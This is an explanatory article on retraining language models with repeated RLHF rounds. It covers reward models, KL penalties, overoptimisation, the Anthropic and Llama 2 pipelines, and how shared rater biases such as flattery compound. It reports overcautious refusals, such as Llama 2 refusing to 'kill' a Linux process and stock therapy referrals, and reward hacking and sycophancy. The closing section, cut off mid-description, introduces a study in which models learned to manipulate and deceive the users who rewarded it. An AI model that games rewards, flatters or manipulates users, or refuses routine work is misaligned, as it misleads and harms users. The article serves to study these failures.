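# Iterative deployment of RLHF: retraining language models on feedback about their own outputs

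## How RLHF works and what repeated deployment adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, towards responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, but most readers can tell which of two letters is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits work from 2017 with popularising the standard form of the method, and names GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models whose makers relied on it. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "post-training", the work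 that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product.

Companies usually apply RLHF more than once. In iterative deployment, they release the tuned model, collect users' reactions to it, and train the next version partly on those reactions. It is still an open question which mistakes this repetition removes and which it makes worse.

### One question, two answers

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate a very large body of text. They then collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For example, suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat, and the model produces two answers. Answer A, the correct one, is to throw the rice away, since some bacteria survive cooking and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy.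 Answer B, written in a warmer tone, is to go ahead and eat the rice as long as it gets piping hot.

A rater reads both answers and picks A. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and many such records make up the preference data. Collection methods vary. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early research that allowed no ties, a public comparison site that did allow them, a ChatGPT screen with two candidate answers side by side, and a plain thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most developers who collect graded comparisons discard the grades and train only on which answer the rater preferred.

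The *reward model* turns these records into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and a response taken together. Developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

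$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out: add ten to every score and no prediction changes. So there is no threshold above which an answer counts as good, only better and worse. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the records:

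$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

Suppose the reward model first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). It predicts a 43% chance that the rater picks A, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises A's score relative to B's. When A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, print this loss with the two scores swapped, which must be a slip, since minimising their version would teach the reward model to favour rejected answers.

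In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the *policy*, written $\pi$, and treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

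The subtracted term is the KL penalty (for Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure). It is zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this step, and it grows as the two part ways. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If A and B were the only possible answers, the best policy would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

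With the score gap of 2 from above and $\beta=1$, a model that gave answer A 30% of the time before training would give it 76% of the time afterwards. It would give answer A 54% of the time with $\beta=2$ and 96% with $\beta=0.5$. Without any penalty, it would never give answer B.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model's scores can be wrong. The reward model has learnt only from the text that raters saw, so its scores are unreliable on very different text. Hard training steers the policy towards whichever of this text happens to score highly. This leads to *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality improves for a while and then falls. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such text, but it doesn't correct the scores.

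### The outer loop

Within a single run of these steps, the reward model stays fixed and only the policy changes. Lambert and Calandra describe a larger loop in which the developer releases the model, gathers data from its users, trains a new reward model on that data and tunes the policy again. According to Casper and colleagues, developers in practice repeat the three steps or run them at the same time, and they can do so with paid raters and without releasing the model.

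Fresh comparisons help because they can include answers that the policy didn't produce before training. In the rice example, suppose raters in the first round tended to reward caution. After training, the policy may produce a new answer C, with four paragraphs of warnings that end in a suggestion to consult a doctor, and the reward model may score C above A. The old comparisons can't correct this because they don't include C, but raters can reject C in new ones. Researchers call data generated by the version of the model in training *on-policy data*.

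Release also changes who judges the answers. A paid rater follows written instructions and compares answers to someone else's question, while a user reacts to an answer to her own question, often without seeing an alternative or meaning to judge anything. In the Interconnects post *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert lists actions that a developer could treat as implicit feedback, such as asking for the answer again, closing the tab or writing an angry message. Recommender systems already learn from such signals. They cost almost nothing to collect and come from real use, but they are hard to interpret, since a user may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it settled the matter. Casper and colleagues think that preference data should ideally resemble the conversations a model will have after release, with extra weight on cases that are hard for the reward model. They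 also expect companies to turn to free data from product users to save money, and warn that such data may be biased or even deliberately poisoned.

### Objective mismatch

*The Alignment Ceiling* is mainly about why the outer loop might be needed. Lambert and Calandra call the problem *objective mismatch*, a term from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which a system first learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. In that setting, more accurate predictions can still lead to worse control. In RLHF, the mismatch is between what the reward model scores, what the evaluations measure and what the developer wants, and they look for it along three links.

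When training a policy against a reward model, engineers usually take a rising reward to mean that the policy is improving, and they use extra computation to find stable runs in which the reward keeps rising. But the reward model that is easiest to optimize against may not be the one whose scores best track quality, so this search can worsen the mismatch between reward and quality.

The reward model also has to fit the evaluations. Developers test it by measuring how often it agrees with human choices held back from training. Agreement usually tops out at 60 to 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to disagreement among raters, which no reward model could remove, but Lambert and Calandra treat the true upper limit as an open research question. In his lecture, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Even if a reward model agreed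 perfectly with the raters, their choices might not match the purpose of the finished product.

Lambert and Calandra expect the link between the policy and the evaluations to contribute least to the problem, but they expect the problem to be easiest to see there. A developer can plot evaluation results alongside reward over training and look for where the two curves separate.

Lambert and Calandra's best-known example of a symptom is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, apparently because the word suggested violence. They also mention ChatGPT's wordiness, hedging and occasional "laziness". *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that gathers these symptoms from other sources. It does not measure how much each link contributes to each symptom, so its ranking of the links is a judgement. Direct preference optimisation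 (DPO) simplifies the pipeline by training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. This ties reward and policy together, but Lambert and Calandra note that choosing the data and evaluations remains as hard as before.

They see the outer loop as a way to reduce mismatch step by step, though it complicates the engineering. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that reward, evaluation and preference data can contaminate one another and become correlated unless researchers hold one component fixed while studying another. Repeated release makes such contamination easy to cause by accident. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up clicks and then approves the new version because it earns more of them, the increase is very weak evidence that the model got better.

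### What a choice between answers measures

All of this takes for granted that a click reveals a preference and that preferences fit on a single scale. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and sort the premises behind it into two groups. Assumptions are premises that some body of theory states openly, such as that human preferences exist, that they can be measured, and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. Presumptions are premises that practitioners act on without stating them, such as that choices between pairs can stand in for human values, that one model can represent many people by pooling their choices, and that the reward remains a sound target when preferences change over time and between contexts.

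The usual theoretical justification for a single scale is a theorem, published by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947, that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. And if half the raters firmly favour A while the other half firmly favour B, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they would be if no rater had a preference.

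Repeated deployment relies most heavily on the assumption that people's preferences are stable over time. An Interconnects essay on costs, rewards and preferences cites three effects from research on recommender systems: people come to like what they see often, they return to what has rewarded them, and their pleasure in any change wears off. Even a well-instructed rater's preferences would therefore drift, and a model of them would always lag behind. The essay does not measure this drift in RLHF raters, so its size is unknown. Lambert and colleagues are especially concerned about indirect signals, such as time on a page or a repeated question, because later rounds of training and release may change the behaviour that produced them.

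None of this shows that RLHF fails. Lambert himself calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well, and ChatGPT's popularity would be hard to explain if comparisons carried no information about what people want. The objection is stronger for later rounds of retraining than for the first.

### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

"Feedback" has so far meant information that people give to developers. In control engineering, it also means any path by which a system's output returns to affect the system. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) distinguish three such paths in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* and explain them using a thermostat.

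In *control feedback*, what a system observes affects what it does next, but the rule it follows stays the same. A thermostat, for example, switches on the furnace when the room is cold. In a chatbot, a user complains that an answer is too long, and the next answer in that conversation is shorter. The complaint has changed the text the model responds to, but not the model.

*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule a system follows. A smart thermostat uses its record of past temperatures to adjust how quickly it turns on the furnace. Similarly, a chatbot developer might collect a month of such complaints, retrain the model on them, and ship a version that gives shorter answers to everyone, including people who liked the long ones. Gilbert and colleagues find this kind of feedback hard to govern because it blurs who is responsible for the outcome. In their example, a person starts watching violent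 extremist videos, the recommender learns from that viewing, and it then shows the person little else.

*Exogenous feedback* changes the world around the system. Finer control of heating may alter what people regard as a comfortable home, and a video recommender may lead creators to make more outrageous videos. People who have read a chatbot's short answers for a year may lose patience with long explanations anywhere, and then rate its next version by that changed taste. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a follow-up paper, distinguishes this from the familiar problem that new data may not resemble old data. The term exogenous feedback emphasizes the cause of the change, which here is the deployed system.

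Lambert and Calandra use the term "exogenous feedback" more loosely, for the whole practice of retraining reward models on user data, and cite Gilbert and colleagues for it. Under the cited paper's definitions, the retraining is behavioural feedback, and only a change in the users or their surroundings is exogenous. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a company may retrain every week on users whose tastes stay the same, and a chatbot may change how its users write without ever being retrained. If both happen at once, the product changes what the developer is trying to measure.

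### Repair or entrenchment

In 2023 John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an invited talk at a machine-learning conference about what happens when developers optimise a stand-in for the goal they care about. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), the abstract for the talk, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, "each of which can widen the gap" between the result people want and the result they get. Lambert's account of the talk on Interconnects gives a reason to think repeated deployment can correct some of this error, although more links in the chain would seem to add to it. One sign of overoptimisation is repetitive text. People dislike it, so they will probably reject it when they compare outputs in the outer loop, and the next reward model will penalise it. Lambert and Calandra also cite Schulman's talk for the use of this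 loop on ChatGPT to reduce evasiveness, long-windedness and other faults.

The main argument for releasing models in steps is that developers cannot foresee or test for every fault, and real users can expose the ones they missed by asking questions nobody anticipated. If each version differs only modestly from the last, the damage from a new fault should stay small, and the developer can withdraw the version or train the fault away. This depends on the people who give feedback noticing the fault and giving lower ratings to responses that show it.

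The opposite expectation starts from faults that people do not notice or that they like. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained to grasp an object using human feedback on flat images. It learnt to move between the viewer and the object, because that looked like a grasp on the screen. They also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters can also make the same mistakes as each other. For example, annotators who have to pick text that satisfies a set of constraints may all drift towards evasive answers. And because RLHF rewards approval, it rewards a model for sounding confident when it is wrong if raters approve of such answers.

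The formulas above show that shared mistakes behave differently from careless ones. Suppose 70% of people believe that thorough reheating makes any rice safe, and so prefer answer B. The best-fitting reward model scores B above A by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and a hundred times as much data from the same population would only make that estimate more precise. With $\beta=1$, a policy that starts evenly split between the two answers gives the wrong one 70% of the time after one round of training. If every round takes the previous round's model as its reference, this rises to 84% after two rounds and 93% after three, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, it stays at 70%. If 70% of people preferred A instead, the same arithmetic would make the wrong answer increasingly rare when the reference is updated each round.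 In this simplified picture, repeated training amplifies whatever most of the feedback favours, and how strongly depends on the choice of reference model.

Researchers disagree about how much of this developers could fix within RLHF. Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes as tractable, but they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks and the ease with which people can be misled as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require something other than RLHF. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, thought many of these labels should be reversed and saw the problems as faults of the current technical set-up. Casper and colleagues also find that RLHF has not cured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, and sometimes amplifies it. They leave open how far RLHF is the cause.

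Exogenous feedback could make the problem worse than calculated, because the 70% could rise. A user who reheats the rice on the chatbot's advice and feels fine the next morning has a new reason to believe answer B, and she will probably approve of it the next time she sees it. Her click then enters the next round's data as if it were independent evidence that the answer was good.

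## Repeated rounds with paid raters: Anthropic, Llama 2 and a simulated test

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was training an assistant to be helpful and hard to misuse. It found that one round of RLHF left its reward models unreliable on the best answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected more comparisons every week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits this project with being the first to use repeated rounds to fix such faults.

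Anthropic had no customers to learn from in this work, so it hired people through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance labour. They chatted with language models of 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. Early on, about twenty people produced some 80% of the data.

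### Why Anthropic went back for more comparisons

A reward model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often people pick each reply. When its scores imply an 88% chance that a person will pick a certain reply, people should pick it about 88% of the time. Anthropic's reward models were well calibrated on the helpfulness data as a whole. But their accuracy fell when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. This was partly because excellent replies are hard to tell apart and tend to have similar scores. The dataset also contained few excellent replies, and new data could fix only this second problem.

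The gap mattered because training drives the policy towards those high scores. To test the effect, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then tuned policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with both. The scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy's answers higher than the independent one did. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive, since two reward models fitted to halves of one dataset may make the same errors.

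Some early policies, for example, recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to their harmlessness data. Because the workers in that task always picked the more harmful reply, the data contained plenty of bad behaviour but hardly any thoughtful answers to troubling messages. A policy could easily learn to score very well by giving a stock refusal or referral.

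Anthropic had few comparisons of high-scoring replies. To collect more, it trained the best policy it could, since a tuned policy mostly writes such replies, and had workers compare what it wrote. It added the new comparisons to its existing data, trained new reward models on the mixture, tuned new policies against those models, and repeated the process. Each time, it trained the new policy from the original starting model rather than from the previous round's policy. Tuning also makes a policy's replies more alike, which would narrow the new data, so Anthropic gave workers several versions of the policy at once.

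This phase lasted about five weeks, with an update roughly every week, and produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Two earlier collections had supplied 44,000 comparisons from a model without RLHF and 52,000 from a set-up in which the model wrote several replies, usually sixteen, and the worker saw the one that an early reward model scored highest. The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness comparisons, so they did not address the gap that led to the therapy advice.

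Workers then chatted with two models side by side, and Anthropic converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Workers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the earlier data. They also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of about 49 points. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to real tasks. The ratings also did not match the reward models' predictions, so the weekly rounds had not removed the problem that prompted them.

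The comparison with the earlier models was not quite fair, because the weekly models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore trained two more policies with identical settings. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the first collection, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three collections. Workers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, though, because a third of the mixture came from the sixteen-reply set-up. Bai and colleagues also say their pool of workers changed during the project and probably improved, so the later comparisons may have contained better judgements.

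### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports about 1.4 million comparisons, collected from annotators in weekly batches. Meta used none of its own users' data. It repeated the process for a reason close to Anthropic's. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a policy whose outputs it was not trained on, so Meta gathered comparisons using the latest version before tuning the next.

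Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two different versions of the model, and graded how strongly they preferred the one they chose on a four-point scale. Unlike most developers, Meta used these grades in training. It subtracted a margin $m$ inside the usual loss, giving $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$. The margin was larger for clearer preferences, so training pushed the scores of those answers further apart.

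Meta's reward models were also more accurate when the difference between two answers was clear. When annotators called one answer "significantly better", the safety reward model agreed with them 94% of the time and the helpfulness reward model 81%. When annotators were close to indifferent, both models agreed with them about 55% of the time. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns from repeated rounds, since more of the new pairs will be close calls if each version writes better answers than the last. Anthropic's data fit this pattern. Its final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of test pairs from the first collection but only 67% of those from the weekly rounds.

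Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it relied on *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the next version learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. After that, Meta added a second step after rejection sampling, training the model further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

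V3 learnt only from answers that V2 had written. It was better overall, but Meta's researchers noticed from reading its outputs that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. They then changed the training so that later versions also learnt from the best answers of all previous ones. *Llama 2* describes the improvement as considerable but gives no figures, and it does not establish why V3 got worse at rhyming. One plausible cause is that each version imitated only the top answers of a single predecessor, and so learnt from a narrower range of text.

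The size of the overall gain depends on who judges it. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2 had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. GPT-4, which Meta used as a more neutral judge, gave Llama 2 a smaller advantage, though its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. On about 4,000 prompts, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The evaluations used different prompts and handled ties differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the advantage was smaller with judges less closely tied to the training target, as one would expect from the objective mismatch that Lambert and Calandra describe.

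Meta also checked whether its reward models were drifting away from human preferences. It scored successive versions of its chat model with another reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, and found no divergence. *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped, but this is a guess, because Meta had no comparable series of models trained without new comparisons. The check was also not fully independent, because Meta's main reward models were also trained partly on public preference data.

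### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Neither company could closely track how far its reward scores had diverged from what people wanted, because that would have taken a huge number of human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, tuned policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

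At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing, which is overoptimisation in its plainest form. The curves were regular enough to fit with a short formula. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the policy before tuning, the gold score after reinforcement learning is roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score is highest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, for example, the best stopping point is at a distance of 10.3, and by 28 the whole gain has gone.

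Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the fall in gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it, so a developer could have got the same benefit by stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

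Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a proxy can mislead. If its score is the true score plus random noise, the top-scoring answers will owe their scores partly to quality and partly to noise. The real gain will then be smaller than the proxy indicates but, under simple assumptions about the noise, still positive. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain why the true score falls after its peak. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout those data, a proxy that learnt to reward length would keep rewarding it long after the extra words stopped helping.

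The formula also gives a prediction about repeated rounds. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a fresh proxy before each. Every step contributes $R(d/k)$, so the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a-b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the developer's gain from repetition. It contains $b$, which Gao and colleagues associate mostly with unfamiliar answers. Repetition does not change the part of the formula that contains $a$, where they place the effect of noise. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption, and they expected the formula to fail for very short steps.

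They also left open how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 10%.

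The theory behind this law assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Repeated rounds violate that assumption, because the later pairs come from a policy already tuned on the earlier labels. Any advantage of repeated rounds over buying more comparisons at the outset would come from this difference.

### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds directly, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters as the simulated rater. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public instruction set for such experiments. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then tuned the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran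 four rounds and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they compared the reward model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

Their main question was what a developer should carry over from one round to the next, and this involves three decisions.

The reward model can learn from the latest 1,000 comparisons, from all those collected so far, or from a sample of all rounds that keeps the total at 1,000. Training on all the comparisons worked best, most clearly at moderate distances from the starting policy (a KL divergence of 50 to 200). Sampling from all rounds did slightly better than using the latest data alone. All three methods greatly improved on the first round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive with every method.

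Some of the advantage of using data from every round must come from quantity, since by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much data as the others. The reward model trained only on the latest data gives better evidence about the effect of repetition. It had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, and the policy started from the same place each time, yet the collapse disappeared. The comparisons now came from a tuned policy, so they included the kind of answers that the reward model had previously scored too highly. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment with equal amounts of data, and the simulated test had no changing pool of workers that could have affected the result.

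A developer also has to decide what to do with the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried discarding them, averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters into a single model. With smaller reward models, these methods performed about equally well, so there was little reason to use the ones that needed more compute. With larger reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

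Whether training improved steadily or failed depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model, as Anthropic had done, was the most reliable method, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the least. Policies trained by continuing overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. By then, the long training had made their answers so uniform that the reward had little variety to select from. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement but could not recover runs that had gone badly wrong. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards whatever the previous policy had learnt and limits how far training can go.

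For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. When all the comparisons were pooled and the policy restarted each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also found a problem that the average scores did not show. Even in later rounds, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores separated again at large distances from the starting policy.

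These results fit poorly with the calculation by Gao and colleagues. If $a$ and $b$ stayed constant and the distances added up, a developer could continue from each round's best policy, and four rounds would yield four times the gain of one. In the simulation, continuing from the last policy was the worst option, which shows that a damaged policy may not recover even with a fresh reward model. The result does not rule out success with short steps, because Wolf and colleagues let each round run well past the point where overoptimisation set in.

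Repeated rounds can only correct errors that the policy's outputs reveal. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if a policy gives the best answer a very small probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it, so raters never get the chance to prefer it. The process is also not certain to converge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models it as a game between the reward model and the policy, because each one's updates change what the other has to respond to. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, so the standard proof that repeated retraining converges does not apply.

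### Errors that raters share

A more basic limit of the simulation is that the gold model applies the same standard in every round, whatever the policy writes, whereas real users may come to like what they have learned to expect from a product. The gold model also serves as both the rater and the definition of a good answer, so the rater in this experiment cannot be wrong.

Wolf and colleagues therefore tested the repair of *coverage errors*, which a reward model makes because its training data contain too few answers of a certain kind. They did not test *shared rater errors*, where most raters prefer the wrong answer for the same reason, so fresh labels repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment leaves out this mismatch between the labels and what people want.

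In a real example, Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected the workers to check many facts, but they note that a dead link is among the easiest falsehoods to catch. A reward model that learns to score such replies highly is predicting its raters' preferences correctly, so its accuracy does not reveal the error. The Elo ratings could not reveal it either, because they came from the same pool of workers.

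Flattery is a more important case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that such a bias grows even when the reward model has unlimited data and the optimisation is exact, assumptions that together rule out coverage errors. It concludes that sycophancy is a property of the preferences themselves, not a failure to model them.

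In the rice example, a mistake that most people shared grew from round to round when each round took the latest model as its reference. A much weaker bias can grow in the same way, and a short derivation gives the rate. Each round maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has to be the same number $\lambda$ for every answer:

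$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is thus the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose a model can answer a question in two equally good ways, one plain and one flattering, and initially gives the flattering answer 10% of the time. Raters slightly overvalue flattery, so the reward model scores the flattering answer higher by $\beta/2$, half the coefficient of the KL penalty. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's cancels the constant $Z$, so each round multiplies the odds of flattery in the reference policy by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65.

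If the developer restarts from the original model every time and measures the penalty from there, the odds go from $1/9$ to $1.65/9$, and the flattering answer's probability becomes about 15%. The next round starts from $1/9$ again and arrives at the same 15%. If the developer instead continues from the latest model and penalises only departures from that one, the factors multiply. After $n$ rounds, the odds are

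$$\frac{1}{9}\,e^{0.5n}.$$

| Round | Restart from the original model | Continue from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 15% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 15% | 58% |

In the right-hand column, the penalty becomes effectively weaker with each round. Five rounds that each multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ have the same effect as one round that multiplies them by $e^{5r/\beta}$, so moving the reference every round amounts to cutting $\beta$ to a fifth. A developer who kept the same $\beta$ throughout might not notice the change.

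Random mistakes accumulate more slowly than shared ones. If the reward model's errors were independent across rounds and equally likely to favour either answer, their typical total after $n$ rounds would grow as $\sqrt{n}$, while the total from a shared error grows as $n$.

A coverage error has a different effect. Suppose that the raters do not prefer flattery, and that the first reward model overrates the flattering answer by the same $\beta/2$ only because it has seen too few examples. The first round again raises the answer's probability to 15%. The new comparisons then include more flattering answers, the raters treat them as no better than the plain ones, and the next reward model scores the two equally. With a restart, the probability returns to 10%. Without one, it stays at 15%, because the penalty now discourages any move away from the latest model and the corrected reward favors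 neither answer. Wolf and colleagues saw far more severe damage, which also persisted without a restart.

Anthropic's procedure belongs in the left-hand column of the table. Llama 2 is harder to place. Meta's rejection sampling trained each version on the highest-scoring answers of an earlier one, so a preference for flattery can pass between versions through those answers, even if training restarts from the original parameters. Meta later pooled the best answers from all earlier versions to restore the model's ability to rhyme, which would probably slow the build-up of this preference but not stop it.

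The percentages in the table assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training does not, so they are not forecasts. Anthropic set its penalty coefficient at 0.001. With a score gap of half that size, raters would choose the flattering answer 50.01% of the time. If they chose it 55% of the time, the gap would be about 200 times the coefficient, and under the formula nearly every answer would become flattering in a single round. In practice training stops long before that, and Bai and colleagues thought that their penalty might have been unnecessary. How much a shared error grows therefore depends mostly on how far the developer lets the policy move in each round, and on whether the next round starts from where the last one stopped.

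## A 2024 experiment with simulated users: who gets manipulated

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so if most raters like flattery, training on their choices makes the model more flattering to everyone. Users reveal much more. They may mention a divorce, a drinking problem or a political view, and some products store notes on past conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it can connect such details with the ratings it receives. In simulations, the model learned to give harmful answers to the users who rewarded them and ordinary answers to the rest, even when the first group was only 2% of users.

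### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. Users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, asked an assistant to book a flight or a table, wanted advice on whether to try something risky for the first time, or raised a political topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings so that the trained model could not succeed by memorising a few. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

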